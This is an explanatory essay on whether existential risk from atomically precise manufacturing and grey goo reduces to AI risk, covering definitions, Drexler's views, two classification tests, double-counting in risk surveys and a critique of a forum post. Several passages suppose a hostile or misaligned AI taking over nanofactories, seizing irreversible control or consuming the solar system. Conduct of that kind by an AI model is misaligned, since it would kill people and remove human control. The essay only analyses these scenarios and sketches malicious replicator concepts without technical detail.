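# Does existential risk from nanotechnology reduce to AI risk?

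## What nanotechnology means in this debate, and what counts as existential

Advanced nanotechnology is proposed molecular-scale machinery that could make a wide range of high-performance products quickly and cheaply. Nobody has built it, and scientists disagree about whether anybody could. Writers on large-scale risk have worried about it since the 1980s. Some argue that it could cause a worldwide catastrophe, but could end humanity's future only if advanced artificial intelligence were involved. Others hold that self-copying machines, or nanotechnology weapons in human hands, could end humanity's future without any AI, so making AI safe would not remove the danger.

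The disagreement is partly about physics and partly about war, but much of it comes from people using "nanotechnology" and "existential" to mean very different things.

### Three things that share a name

Most of what people call nanotechnology today has little to do with this debate. The US government's National Nanotechnology Initiative defines nanotechnology as the understanding and control of matter between roughly 1 and 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre). That includes carbon nanotubes, DNA that folds into designed shapes, and microscopes that can push single atoms across a surface. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, published a brief investigation, *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing*, in 2015. Its staff knew of no argument that this everyday kind of nanotechnology could cause a global catastrophe. The money also went to the everyday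 kind. The 2015 federal budget gave the Initiative more than $1.5 billion, while nobody was running a focused programme to develop the technology that worries people.

That technology is atomically precise manufacturing (APM), in which machines assemble small molecules into products with each atom in a specified place. The idea comes from the American engineer K. Eric Drexler, who introduced the word "nanotechnology" for it in 1986. By the time of his conversation with Open Philanthropy (2015), the word often referred to largely unrelated work in materials science.

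*My thoughts on nanotechnology strategy research as an EA cause area*, an essay written for the effective altruism (EA) movement, distinguishes three grades of APM. "Core" APM is any atomically precise nanoscale machinery that mechanically joins small molecules into useful products. Living cells already contain it, since ribosomes join amino acids into proteins. "Complex" APM has very stiff parts, works in a vacuum at many operations per second, and feeds larger assembly systems. "Consequential" APM does all this and also makes a wide range of very high-performance goods for $1,000 a kilogram or less, with each kilogram of machinery making a kilogram of product in three days or less. Ribosomes show only that core APM is possible, while the argument about existential risk concerns consequential APM, or any other nanoscale machinery with roughly the same capabilities.

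A replicator is a machine that can build a working copy of itself. A free-living replicator would do this outdoors, using whatever materials and energy it found there. "Grey goo" is the scenario in which such machines multiply uncontrollably and destroy the biosphere.

Grey goo is easily confused with APM. The EA essay lists several ways in which advanced nanotechnology could raise existential risk, including wide access to nuclear weapons or dangerous pathogens and new kinds of weapons for states. Of the listed effects, only grey goo requires new nanoscale devices as products. The others require only an extremely powerful and flexible factory. So even a proof that grey goo could never end humanity without AI would not cover the risks from the factory's other products.

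### How a nanofactory would work

Drexler's mature design for APM is the nanofactory, a machine that would turn simple chemicals into finished goods and might fit on a desk or be considerably larger. Open Philanthropy based its summary of the working parts on a conversation with him, and took the performance figures from his technical book *Nanosystems* (1992).

The feedstock consists of small molecules of common elements such as carbon, oxygen, nitrogen and silicon. Inside the factory, arrays of nanoscale devices bind these molecules, and tiny motors and gearboxes carry them into place. There a device positions a reactive molecule against the growing part so that a chemical bond forms at that spot, a process called mechanosynthesis. In a chemist's flask, molecules drift in solution and react where they happen to collide, whereas a nanofactory would position them with a precision of about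 0.1 nanometres, roughly the width of an atom.

A data file specifies the position and order of all these steps, much as it does for a 3D printer. The first products are very small parts, which later stages join into bigger ones. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) describes one such layout, proposed in 2003 by Chris Phoenix, co-founder of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology. Phoenix had recognised that molecular manufacturing takes more than mechanosynthesis, and his plan builds up through a hierarchy of sizes, with huge numbers of assembly steps running in parallel.

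The steps have to run in parallel because a single device would be far too slow to meet Drexler's figures, which are more than a million operations per second for each device and under 10,000 seconds (a little less than three hours) to build a one-kilogram object. At a million operations per second, a device performs 10^10 operations in 10,000 seconds. A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10^25 atoms, so if each operation placed a single atom, the job would take about 5 × 10^15 devices.

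The data file could also describe another nanofactory, which the first machine would most likely make as several pieces that fit together. *Nanosystems* describes production systems that could double their own stock in under 10,000 seconds. At that rate, with enough feedstock and power, one kilogram of machinery would become about 400 kilograms in a day. Even at the more modest threshold for consequential APM, where a machine takes three days to make its own weight, that kilogram would become roughly a tonne in a month. Such growth is one reason nanofactories worry people who think about weapons, because a tiny industrial base could become a large one very quickly.

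A nanofactory need not contain anything that could survive outside it. It depends on its owner for feedstock, power and instructions, and stops when they stop. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes a simple example called exponential assembly, in which tiny robotic arms on two surfaces build more arms, doubling in number until they cover both surfaces. Their parts are made by lithography, the process chipmakers use, and their power and control signals also come from outside. The arms can multiply exponentially, as bacteria do, but an arm dropped in a field could not make more arms. Freitas and Merkle call the system very "inherently safe".

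A free-living replicator would also have to find raw materials in natural mixtures, turn them into parts, get energy from its surroundings, and carry its own instructions. Someone designing a nanofactory would have no reason to include these abilities. A nanofactory might still help someone deliberately produce such a replicator, but Open Philanthropy's staff were highly uncertain how much it would help.

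### Drexler's change of view on grey goo

The picture of nanotechnology as a swarm came from Drexler. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), he described microscopic "assemblers" that would bond atoms into almost any stable pattern, and called those that could build copies of themselves "replicators". He cited living cells as proof that molecular machines can build complicated things. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, says in its history *The Ultimate Manufacturing Technology* that images of microbes arose naturally from that starting point.

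The warning did too. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* quotes a passage from the 1986 book in which artificial plants with leaves no more efficient than solar cells crowd out real plants, and tough, omnivorous artificial bacteria spread on the wind like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days".

Drexler's own designs soon moved away from this. He and others worked out that microscopic replicating assemblers were far from the most efficient way to manufacture with atomic precision, and they replaced the swarm with an apparatus about the size of a microwave oven. The public image didn't change. Drexler (2004) tried to change it in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, which called the grey goo scenario "an obsolete distraction".

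His reasoning came from "Safe Exponential Manufacturing", a paper he had just written with Phoenix. They argued that systems that do not self-replicate offer a simpler and more efficient route to molecular manufacturing, so nobody has an incentive to do the difficult engineering that anything like a runaway replicator would require. The designs had dropped the small self-replicating machine, though a nanofactory that makes a second nanofactory has still, in a loose sense, copied itself. Drexler wished he had started sooner to describe a nanofactory as a bulky box with a fan and rubber feet, about as mobile as a desktop printer.

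He wrote that physical law permits runaway replication of the grey goo kind, but that if he could name the scenario again he would choose something duller, such as "deliberately engineered dangerous self-replication". He thought the chief danger was what people would choose to do with powerful technologies amid economic and strategic competition. A newspaper summary that he quoted, though he complained it was muddled, ranked powerful non-replicating weapons above grey goo as a danger.

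This is a good argument about accidents, since a factory that contains no free-living replicators cannot leak any. It is much weaker against malice, because someone who wants to destroy the biosphere has an incentive to build such replicators that an ordinary engineer lacks. Phoenix seems to accept this. Open Philanthropy reports that he has argued that someone will probably try to make grey goo eventually, though he and Drexler both expect other dangers from APM to be more likely and to come sooner. Drexler also had a stake in the matter. According to the Foresight history, the goo scenario was a major obstacle to scientists taking his proposal seriously, because they did not want to be blamed for building dangers they thought impossible.

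But people outside the field had reached a similar view of accidents. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, rated accidental goo a smaller concern than deliberate release. He pointed out that engineers could avoid self-replication altogether, make the machines depend on a chemical that does not occur in the wild, seal them in, or design them so that almost any mutation would disable them. He worried that real institutions might not let engineers be so careful. Nuclear technology can in principle stay entirely peaceful, but states built arsenals and put them on hair-trigger alert.

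### Catastrophic, existential and extinction risks

Bostrom's paper also offers a starting definition of "existential" risk. He sorts risks by scope, meaning how many people they affect, and by intensity, meaning how badly. The victims of an "endurable" disaster can recover or find ways to cope, even if it is dreadful, while a "terminal" one kills them or permanently cripples their prospects. An existential risk is both global and terminal, so the bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life that originated on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". For the nanotechnology question, it is simplest to put this in terms of people, as a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential.

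Global catastrophic risk is a much wider class than existential risk. Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, use the term loosely for anything that might do serious damage to human well-being on a global scale. They set no exact threshold, but an earthquake that killed 10,000 people or did $10 billion of damage would fall short, while a pandemic that killed 10 million or cost $10 trillion would qualify, even if it spared some region. By this standard global catastrophes have happened many times, including the Black Death and the two world wars. Existential risks are an especially severe subset, and they need to be managed differently because nobody could learn from the first existential disaster and do better next time.

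Suppose a war with nanotechnology weapons killed nine people in ten. Out of a population of about eight billion, that is more than seven billion deaths, some 700 times the 10 million marker. If the survivors rebuilt, the war would still count as endurable in Bostrom's sense. Bostrom thought recovery was not completely certain, because a primitive society might find the easily available resources already gone. If the survivors never recovered, the same war would be an existential disaster of the type he calls a "crunch", in which human life continues but its potential to develop is permanently blocked.

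This case also exposes a weakness in the definition, because nobody could know on the day the war ended which kind of disaster it had been. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) finds the notion not completely clear. She discusses, among other choices, whether to define it *ex post*, by how things turn out, or *ex ante*, by what the event does to humanity's prospects at the time. If a nanotechnology war carried a one-in-five chance of permanent collapse but the survivors eventually recovered, it might count as an existential catastrophe on some *ex ante* definitions but not on an *ex post* one.

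A disaster that kills everyone is easier to classify, because it is catastrophic, existential and an extinction all at once. Bostrom classes it as a "bang", and his list of possible bangs clearly treats nanotechnology as able to cause one by itself. He ranked the entries roughly by how probable he thought them, more to start a discussion than to assert anything firmly. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first, badly programmed superintelligent AI fourth, and accidental grey goo sixth. The difficulty is whether a disaster would in fact kill everyone. Replicators that killed 99.99 percent of humanity would leave around 800,000 people alive, and much of the argument over whether goo needs intelligence is about whether it could kill those survivors without it.

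A world tyranny that killed hardly anyone would still count as an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition if it were permanent. He classes a Nazi-style Reich that lasted for a decade as an endurable disaster, because humanity could eventually recover from it, however horrible it was. But a world government that could use advanced surveillance or mind control to prevent revolt might permanently limit human development, which he calls a "crunch". Anyone who claims that nanotechnology is existential only through AI therefore has to show that, without advanced AI, nanotechnology could neither cause extinction nor let a government make its rule permanent.

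The lower boundary of "catastrophic" also causes confusion. One online defence of the view that grey goo needs AI counts hurricanes as catastrophic risks because they do a lot of damage but could not eliminate humanity. Most hurricanes fall far below the markers in Bostrom and Cirkovic's 2008 definition. A writer who grants that nanotechnology is "catastrophic" in the hurricane sense therefore concedes little, but a reader using the 2008 definition may think the writer has conceded much more.

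APM can count as an existential risk even though we do not yet know whether it is possible. Bostrom counts a risk as real if the outcome has some probability given the best knowledge of the time. Before the first atomic test, some of the people involved worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. We now know it could not have, but Bostrom still treats the test as the first human-made existential risk.

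### Which AI

A nanofactory would run on software, and a replicator would follow some kind of program, so whether nanotechnology risk reduces to AI risk depends partly on what counts as AI. Transformative AI is AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, a definition that *My thoughts on nanotechnology strategy research as an EA cause area* takes from Open Philanthropy. This definition specifies the AI's effects but not how it works or how intelligent it is. Superintelligence is defined by ability, as AI much more capable than humans across virtually all domains.

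Alignment is the task of making an AI system pursue the aims that its designers or users intend. In Bostrom's example of a failure, someone asks a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked.

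## What it means for one risk to depend on another

Bostrom's runaway calculator is plainly an AI disaster, although the AI would presumably need very advanced manufacturing to rebuild the solar system. Other cases are harder to classify. A government might ask an obedient AI to design a nanoscale weapon and then use it. People might release replicators that are deadly only because of the software inside them. Someone who says that nanotechnology is an existential risk "only through AI" could mean any of these cases, and the claim is different for each.

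### Five readings of "only through AI"

Suppose "advanced AI" means transformative AI or superintelligence, so that ordinary control software doesn't count. The claim can then mean at least five things:

1. AI as component: the machines that do the damage must themselves run advanced AI, because mindless machines could not end humanity's future.
2. AI as designer: people cannot develop dangerous nanotechnology unless advanced AI does some of the design or construction.
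3. AI as user: only an AI acting on its own aims, and never a person or a government, would use nanotechnology in a way that ended humanity's future.
4. AI first: advanced AI will arrive before advanced nanotechnology, and will change the world so much that any later danger from nanotechnology will depend on how AI turned out.
5. Shared remedy: solving alignment would also remove the existential risk from nanotechnology.

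People slide between these easily, but none of them entails all the others.

Even if replicators need advanced AI on board to find materials and evade countermeasures, a person could still release them on purpose. AI would be a necessary component, but solving alignment would not help, because the AI would already be doing what that person wanted.

Or suppose an AI works out how to build a weapon that no human team could have designed, and gives the plans to the officials who asked for them. The weapon could be as mindless as a landmine, and the officials would decide when to use it. In this case, AI is needed only to design the weapon.

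AI could also be the only dangerous user of a technology it did not help create. People might build nanofactories without AI and never use them to cause an existential catastrophe, but a hostile AI could take over the factories and do so.

The order in which the technologies arrive is even weaker evidence that one risk depends on the other. If AI comes in 2035 and nanotechnology in 2100, people in 2100 might still be able to build and release mindless replicators without AI's help. *My thoughts on nanotechnology strategy research as an EA cause area* gives a practical reason to care about the order: after transformative AI, "everything goes crazy" and useful plans become hard to make. That may be a good reason to work on something else today, but it doesn't make the later risk from nanotechnology a risk from AI.

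A shared remedy is the easiest of these relations to mistake for a causal one. Toby Ord, the philosopher who surveyed existential risks in *The Precipice* (2020), said on episode 72 of the 80,000 Hours podcast (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020) that no known method of deflecting asteroids works on the ones big enough to threaten an existential catastrophe. An aligned superintelligence might well find a method that does, but that wouldn't make asteroids an AI risk. Similarly, aligned AI might protect people from grey goo that they could have made without AI.

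A weaker claim is that AI would make dangerous nanotechnology arrive sooner. The EA essay suggests that AI well short of transformative could bring surprisingly fast progress, and cites AlphaFold, which predicts how proteins fold. But AI is not a necessary designer if people could eventually develop the technology without it.

### Two tests

Two tests sort most of these cases. A risk passes the no-AI test if the catastrophe would still be possible in a world without advanced AI, which makes it an independent existential risk. A risk passes the obedient-AI test if the catastrophe would still be possible in a world where AI does what its users want, so alignment alone would not remove it.

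A risk can pass either test and fail the other:

| Scenario | Possible without advanced AI? | Possible if AI does what its users want? |
|---|---|---|
| People build and release mindless replicators that even AI could not stop | Yes | Yes |
| A person has an obedient AI design a weapon that people could not have designed | No | Yes |
| A hostile AI develops nanotechnology and turns it on everyone | No | No |
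| Replicators escape from a human project, but obedient AI would reliably contain them | Yes | No |

The weapon in the second row is the hardest case. It depends completely on AI, because it would not exist without AI, yet making AI obedient does nothing to prevent it and could make things worse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current alignment techniques, and foreseeable improvements to them, plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse by humans. They think alignment methods could in principle avoid this side effect, and that good governance and ways of controlling AI systems are very important for preventing misuse.

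Whether nanotechnology risk "reduces to AI risk" depends partly on whether AI risk includes misuse. Even careful lists of risks can be vague about this. Ord puts the chance that "unaligned artificial intelligence" causes an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in ten. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* points out that this heading could cover AI that isn't trying to do what its operators want, AI that tries but makes a catastrophic mistake, AI that faithfully serves a malicious operator, and AI that unsettles nuclear strategy as a side effect of its intended job. The second-row weapon is an AI risk if the term covers all of these, but not if it covers only disobedient AI.

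The comparison should be between how likely the catastrophe would be in each of the imagined worlds, not just whether it would be possible, because almost anything is possible. If removing advanced AI cut the chance of a nanotechnology catastrophe from 2 percent to 0.1 percent, an independent risk would remain, but 95 percent of the original risk would have depended on AI.

### The tests outside nanotechnology

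False alarms that could start a nuclear war are much older than AI warning systems. A war that starts because an AI warning system reports an attack that isn't happening therefore seems to fail the no-AI test only when the test is applied to that exact sequence of events, which needs AI. Wiblin and colleagues relate a US airman's claim that he witnessed a false alarm in 1962. He says two airmen were ordered to run through a tunnel to another missile's launch site and shoot the lieutenant there if he kept refusing to abort his launch. *Modelling Great Power conflict as an existential risk factor* (2022), by poppinfresh, also notes that unintended nuclear use nearly happened several times during the Cold War.

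Nuclear war by false alarm therefore passes the no-AI test, even though this particular war would not have happened without the AI. The test has to apply to kinds of catastrophe rather than to particular events, because any disaster involving a computer would fail it if described in enough detail.

Here the result of the obedient-AI test depends on what obedience means. The warning system was trying to do what its users wanted but made a mistake. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, separates mistakes from misalignment, misuse and "structural" risks. The paper predicts that severe harm is significantly less likely to come from mistakes than from misuse or misalignment, because mistakes involve no adversary and ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, can do a lot to prevent such harm. If alignment concerns only the aims an AI pursues, a perfectly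 aligned system could still give the false warning, and the war passes this test as well.

A pathogen designed with AI help is closer to the nanotechnology case. People have made biological weapons without AI, as Japan did when it used bubonic plague against China in the Second World War. Ord most fears a pathogen deliberately made far worse than anything in nature, and he puts the existential risk from engineered pandemics at about one in 30 over the next century. He mentions cults that might want to kill everyone, but adds that they have far fewer resources than a military.

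If a military could make the pathogen without AI, the risk passes the no-AI test, and AI only increases the number of people who could make it. If nobody could make it without AI, the risk fails that test. Both versions pass the obedient-AI test, since an attacker wants an AI that follows instructions. Nanotechnology weapons are similar, except that biological weapons already exist and advanced nanotechnology doesn't, so it is much harder to say what people could do without AI.

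### Direct risks and risk factors

In the scenarios so far, nanotechnology kills people directly, but it could also raise the chance that something else does. Ord distinguishes existential risks, such as an asteroid that could itself destroy humanity's long-term potential, from existential risk factors, which increase the total risk whether or not they could destroy that potential directly.

He measures a risk factor by asking how far total existential risk would fall without it. He guesses that ruling out war between great powers for the next century would reduce the total by about a tenth. Since he puts the total at one in six, such a war would account for roughly one in 60, or 1.7 percentage points, compared with one in a million for asteroids and comets. Someone working to prevent such a war could therefore be doing far more to reduce existential risk than someone tracking asteroids,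 even if the work sounds less related to it.

The same thing can be both a direct risk and a risk factor. Ord told Fitch in an interview about the book that climate change matters more as a risk factor than as a direct risk. In the essay on great-power conflict, poppinfresh describes three ways rivalry can lead to catastrophe. Tension can make other dangers worse, for instance by speeding up weapons development. A war can kill everyone or permanently ruin civilisation. A war can also leave survivors too weak to withstand the next disaster. poppinfresh left the effects of tension out of a numerical model because they were too uncertain, and this problem is common with risk factors.

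Nanotechnology could take all three routes. Replicators that killed everyone would be a direct risk. A race to build nanofactories might frighten rival states into a nuclear war, and a war with nanotechnology weapons might leave a small group of survivors who then died in a pandemic. Neither of the last two routes requires AI. So even if nanotechnology could not kill everyone directly without AI, it could still be an existential risk without AI.

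Nanotechnology might also be a risk factor for an AI catastrophe. According to the EA essay, it is very plausible that nanotechnology, if it came first, would bring transformative AI forward by making computers cheaper and more powerful. In that case AI would cause the catastrophe, but preventing or delaying nanotechnology might still make it less likely.

Ord worries that people could use the idea to justify whatever they already wanted to work on. Someone who favours better education, for example, could point out that it probably lowers existential risk a little. Ord is also sceptical of stories in which two separate disasters have to coincide. If each has a one-in-100 chance and they are independent, the chance of both is only one in 10,000. But independence is a bad assumption for AI and nanotechnology. If advanced AI would quickly develop nanotechnology, the chance of getting both could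 be nearly as high as the chance of getting the AI.

### Counting the same scenario twice

Lists of risks usually have one entry for AI and another for nanotechnology. A scenario that involves both can end up in each.

Take some invented numbers. Suppose that the chance of an existential catastrophe this century is 10 percent, made up of three scenarios that exclude one another:

- a hostile AI destroys humanity without nanotechnology: 6 percent
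- a hostile AI destroys humanity with nanotechnology: 3 percent
- people destroy humanity with nanotechnology and no AI: 1 percent

A forecaster asked about AI should answer 9 percent, and one asked about nanotechnology should answer 4 percent. Both answers are right. But anyone who adds them gets 13 percent, because the 3 percent has gone in twice. The correct sum subtracts the overlap:

P(AI or nanotechnology) = P(AI) + P(nanotechnology) − P(both) = 9 + 4 − 3 = 10 percent.

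Ord's buttons give the same result. Removing AI would take away nine-tenths of the risk. Removing nanotechnology would take away up to four-tenths, or less if the hostile AI could use a pathogen instead. Those shares can add up to 130 percent. As Ord says of risk factors, they "don't have to add to one", because pressing one button changes how much risk the next can remove. With AI already gone, the nanotechnology button removes only the last 1 percent.

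Counting the shared scenario only under AI corrects the total but leaves just 1 percent under nanotechnology. A reader might then conclude that preventing dangerous nanotechnology could lower the total risk by at most 1 percentage point, when it might lower it by as much as 4.

Real surveys use risk categories that overlap. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, report an informal poll of people at a conference in Oxford. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction before 2100 was 5 percent for molecular nanotechnology weapons and 5 percent for superintelligent AI. A superintelligence that kills everyone with nanotechnology weapons could count under both headings. The war categories overlap too, since the 4 percent for all wars should already include the 1 percent for nuclear wars.

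The eight named risks add up to about 17.6 percent, close to the 19 percent that respondents gave when asked separately about extinction from any cause. The entries could still overlap, because the 19 percent also covers dangers with no entry of their own, and medians from separate questions need not add up. Sandberg and Bostrom advise taking the results with a grain of salt.

The forecasting site Metaculus words its questions differently but leaves the same gap. In its *Ragnarök Question Series* (2018), forecasters assume that a global catastrophe happens and estimate the probability that it will be "due to" a particular cause. The forecasts have stood at 28 percent for an AI failure and 2 percent for a nanotechnology failure. A forecaster who imagines a hostile AI using nanotechnology could reasonably count that catastrophe under both causes or only under AI. The 2 percent forecast is therefore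 a poor guide to how much nanotechnology risk would remain without AI.

Some overlap between risk estimates is correct, because more than one catastrophe can happen. A commenter on *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, which collects Metaculus forecasts, observes that the world could suffer a nuclear catastrophe in 2030 and an engineered pandemic in 2060. These would be separate events, so each would belong in its own entry.

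Ord's definition of existential catastrophe helps somewhat in classifying a single event that involves both AI and nanotechnology. He dates the catastrophe to the moment humanity loses its potential, which may come well before anyone dies. If an AI takes irreversible control and only then builds nanotechnology to kill people, the catastrophe happens before the nanotechnology exists, and it belongs under AI alone. If the AI needs nanotechnology to take control, both are causes, and the scenario needs its own entry.

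## The argument that a runaway replicator needs intelligence to end humanity

Mindless replicators that killed everyone would be the clearest case of a nanotechnology risk that does not depend on AI. If no mindless replicator could do that, it would be much easier to claim that nanotechnology risk reduces to AI risk. *Grey Goo Requires AI*, a short, informal post from the early 2020s by the pseudonymous blogger harsimony, argues that none could. It appeared on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and the dangers of AI. Harsimony made a better argument in replies to comments than in the post itself.

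Grey goo was not originally imagined as intelligent. Drexler's 1986 replicators, as University of Toronto Magazine describes them, needed only sunlight, wind and naturally occurring chemicals. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, which prefers the term "global ecophagy", also doesn't mention intelligence in its account of the danger. Michael Crichton's 2002 novel *Prey* does feature evolving machines, in the form of swarms of tiny flying robots that infect people.

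### Two arguments in one post

The post begins by listing what a self-replicating machine needs, including a source of energy and a way to move to fresh material. The machine has to identify the elements around it, dig them up and refine them, for instance by smelting ore into metal. Then it has to make components, assemble them into a new machine and give that machine a copy of the blueprint. Something also has to decide what the machine does next. The damage is limited by where the machine can travel. One with wheels could convert a continent, and one with a boat could convert the whole Earth.

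None of this requires AI. By harsimony's own account, the instructions could be as simple as "go straight", and engineers had invented most of the processes by the mid-twentieth century. The list also describes a travelling mine and factory better than a microbe. A bacterium has no instrument for identifying elements. It absorbs the few substances it can use and starves where they run out.

The case for needing AI rests on two other arguments, which the post runs together. One is about evolution:

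1. A replicator carries a blueprint and some instructions, however simple.
2. Copying sometimes goes wrong. Most errors break the machine, but a few help it spread.
3. Machines with helpful errors leave more copies, so replicators drift away from what their designers intended. Given enough time, some become intelligent.
4. Replicators are dangerous only because they can change their behaviour or develop intelligence.
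5. So the danger is really a failure of AI alignment.

The other is about defence:

1. To end humanity, replicators would have to out-compete it permanently for vital resources.
2. People would defend at least some of those resources, perhaps with replicators of their own.
3. Beating that defence would mean outsmarting humanity "in some sense".
4. Only replicators with powerful AI inside them could do that.
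5. So replicators without AI are not an existential risk.

The fourth step of the defence argument comes from the post's opening summary, and the other steps come from harsimony's replies to commenters. A reader can reject either argument and keep the other. For example, replicators that never evolved might still need AI to get past human defenders.

### Would replicators evolve into something dangerous?

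To show how mutation could cause trouble, harsimony imagines a machine instructed to move 1 km west, make one copy, and repeat. The experimenter waits a few kilometres to the west to switch off the copies as they arrive. The first one arrives with others lined up behind it only a metre apart, because a cosmic ray has deleted the "k" in "km". This supposedly makes the mutant a thousand times fitter. The experimenter later notices another line of machines heading north, because one machine's compass magnet formed badly.

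The thousandfold advantage is too high an estimate, because it would hold only if the machines spent almost all their time travelling. If the 1 km trip took an hour and making a copy took ten, the mutant would need a little over ten hours per copy instead of eleven, so it would multiply only about 10 percent faster. Machines a metre apart would also soon compete for the same ore.

A more basic problem with the northbound line is that the bad magnet is a manufacturing defect, not an error in the blueprint. A machine with a bad magnet would wander north, but its copies would have good magnets and head west. Natural selection can work only on errors that pass from parent to copy, so a defect like this could be a nuisance without starting a new lineage.

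Errors in the blueprint pass to later copies, but a commenter objected that engineers could make them vanishingly rare. Cells proofread and repair DNA, contrary to the commenter's claim that it has no error correction, but engineers could go much further. They could attach a checksum, a short number calculated from the entire blueprint, and have each machine recalculate it before copying and stop if the result didn't match. A random error would pass a 256-bit checksum about once in 10^77 tries. A hundred doublings would turn one machine into about 10^30, roughly the number of bacteria on Earth. Even if all of them received damaged blueprints, the chance that any would pass the check would be about one in 10^47.

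The commenter also suggested encrypting the blueprint. A single wrong bit would then scramble all the instructions and leave a useless machine instead of a slightly different one.

The checker itself could fail, though. Suppose a blueprint error and a checker failure each have a one-in-ten-billion chance of happening in any given copy. If they are independent, both would happen together in about one of every 10^20 copies, or ten billion times among 10^30 machines. With three independent checkers that all had to approve the blueprint, the expected number of uncaught errors would fall to one ten-billionth. Real faults are seldom fully independent, so these invented figures understate the risk. Still, someone who wanted almost no mutation could probably get it by accepting a somewhat slower machine.

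harsimony's replies don't defend the evolution argument against this objection. It keeps some force against careless engineers, who might leave the checks out. In the commenter's view, active malice would be enough to produce grey goo, and competent engineering with goo in mind would be enough to avoid it. The commenter did not know what to expect from incompetent engineers who had never considered the danger.

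Evolution looks like a slow way for even unchecked machines to become intelligent. The post cites humans as proof that evolution can produce intelligence, and calls people a physical manifestation of the grey goo scenario. It also mentions the mathematician John von Neumann's universal constructor, a theoretical self-reproducing machine meant partly to explore how machines could grow more complex through mutation. But life on Earth took billions of years to produce humans, and most lineages never became intelligent. Machines might evolve faster, but replicators that could wipe people out without intelligence would presumably do so long before they evolved any. If they couldn't, people would have a very long time to get rid of them.

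The post undermines the claim that replicators become dangerous only through intelligence. harsimony expects replicators to cause havoc well before any machine becomes intelligent, by multiplying too fast, going where they shouldn't and consuming cities. harsimony counts this as an alignment problem too, because the machines no longer do what their designers intended, but a machine that has lost the letter "k" has a software bug. If every such bug is an AI alignment failure, then so is a missile that flies to the wrong coordinates, and the claim that grey goo requires AI means little more than that it requires instructions.

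So the evolution argument can't show that replicators need advanced AI to be dangerous. At most, it describes one way careless people might create AI by accident.

### What a fixed routine could do

In the post, harsimony also argues that replicators would need intelligence to make complicated choices about where to find resources, how to compete with rivals and how to redesign themselves for different materials, since no machine can make metal parts from hydrogen.

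A commenter replied that a replicator could be a threat without being able to eat everything. One that needed only carbon dioxide and water would not need onboard AI, because both are plentiful in the air and the oceans. Another commenter thought that someone might make such a replicator by modifying *E. coli* or another simple bacterium. It is far from clear that anyone could build a whole working machine out of only carbon, hydrogen and oxygen. But if the machine needed another element, intelligence would not remove that need.

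Here harsimony relied on the distinction between catastrophic and existential risks, agreeing that nanotechnology could be catastrophic but denying it could be existential without AI. The thread also contains a more severe version of the carbon dioxide case, in which an airborne "mould" grows on every surface and uses up all the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. The planet would freeze, and anyone trying to escape the mould would have to live in a hermetically sealed space.

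The mould is a problem for the first two steps of the defence argument, which treat the struggle as a competition over resources that people can guard, such as a warehouse or a field. People can't guard the climate in the same way, and the mould could do its damage over the open ocean without getting past anyone's defences. People could still try to kill it, and physical limits might make it too slow to matter, but neither depends on how intelligent the mould is.

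Another commenter, Richard Kennaway, asked why grey goo should need so many abilities when Covid and other plagues manage without them. harsimony answered with the comparison to hurricanes, which is partly fair, since no plague has ever killed everyone. But plagues do show that something mindless can get around human countermeasures. A virus can become less susceptible to a vaccine without any intelligence, because a huge number of copying errors occur as it replicates, and the ones that help it spread become common.

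This also creates a difficulty for anyone designing a replicator as a weapon. Error checking would keep the machines' plan from changing, but it would also prevent them from evolving a way around a new defence. If the designer allowed mutation, the machines might adapt, but most mutants would not work and the rest might not do what the designer wanted.

A runaway replicator might need only a good enough plan to end humanity. One commenter suspected that "a very smart and malevolent human" could design something world-ending, and described a machine that looks like an ant. It has an extremely poisonous bite and can copy itself in an hour from any organic material, including wood, grass, plastic and human flesh. It looks for dark, dirty corners to copy itself in, and as soon as there are a few copies, some leave, so that the ants don't build up in one rubbish bin where somebody would notice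 them. Now and then they build a small long-distance drone that sprinkles more ants far away.

The ants would be hard to fight, but none of their behaviour requires them to understand people. They would look for dark corners whether or not anyone was hunting them, because their designer worked out in advance where people were likely to look and programmed them accordingly.

The commenter compared this to a computer virus. Someone who writes one may know a lot about SQL injection, a trick in which text typed into a web form gets a database to run it as a command. The virus only enters the same string into every text box it finds. If the database has the flaw, the attack works without the virus having any understanding of databases.

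harsimony agreed that a malevolent designer could make something world-ending, on the condition that the goo had "some sort of intelligence" that could thwart countermeasures. On this view the case is nearly identical to a malicious person building a dangerous AI, and the existential risk comes from the goo's intelligence, with replication and nanotechnology adding nothing essential.

But the argument needs the ants to resemble a dangerous AI in how they respond to failure, and that is where the resemblance is weakest. A dangerous AI could notice that a plan had failed and think of another, including one its maker had never considered, whereas the ants would carry on with the old plan. Once people discovered that the ants always gathered in dark corners, they could put poison or traps there, just as programmers can close the flaw that a computer virus exploits. Intelligence would clearly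 help the goo, but to show that goo *requires* it, harsimony would have to show that people would always have time to find the weakness and use it.

### Speed and a head start

The commenter who invented the ants doubted that people would have time for much engineering, because perhaps only a few days would pass between someone noticing a problem and almost everyone being dead. The goo could not reach the International Space Station and might not reach submarines, but today's submarines rely on food from outside.

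Repeated doubling is why this could happen, but the scenario assumes a lot. If every ant made one copy an hour and none were lost, a single ant would have more than eight billion descendants after 33 hours, or about one for every person alive. Spreading them around the world would take longer, since a drone flying at 100 km an hour would need more than eight days to travel the 20,000 km or so to the far side of the Earth. An attacker could shorten this by releasing ants in many cities at once, which would take more preparation but wouldn't require the ants to be more intelligent.

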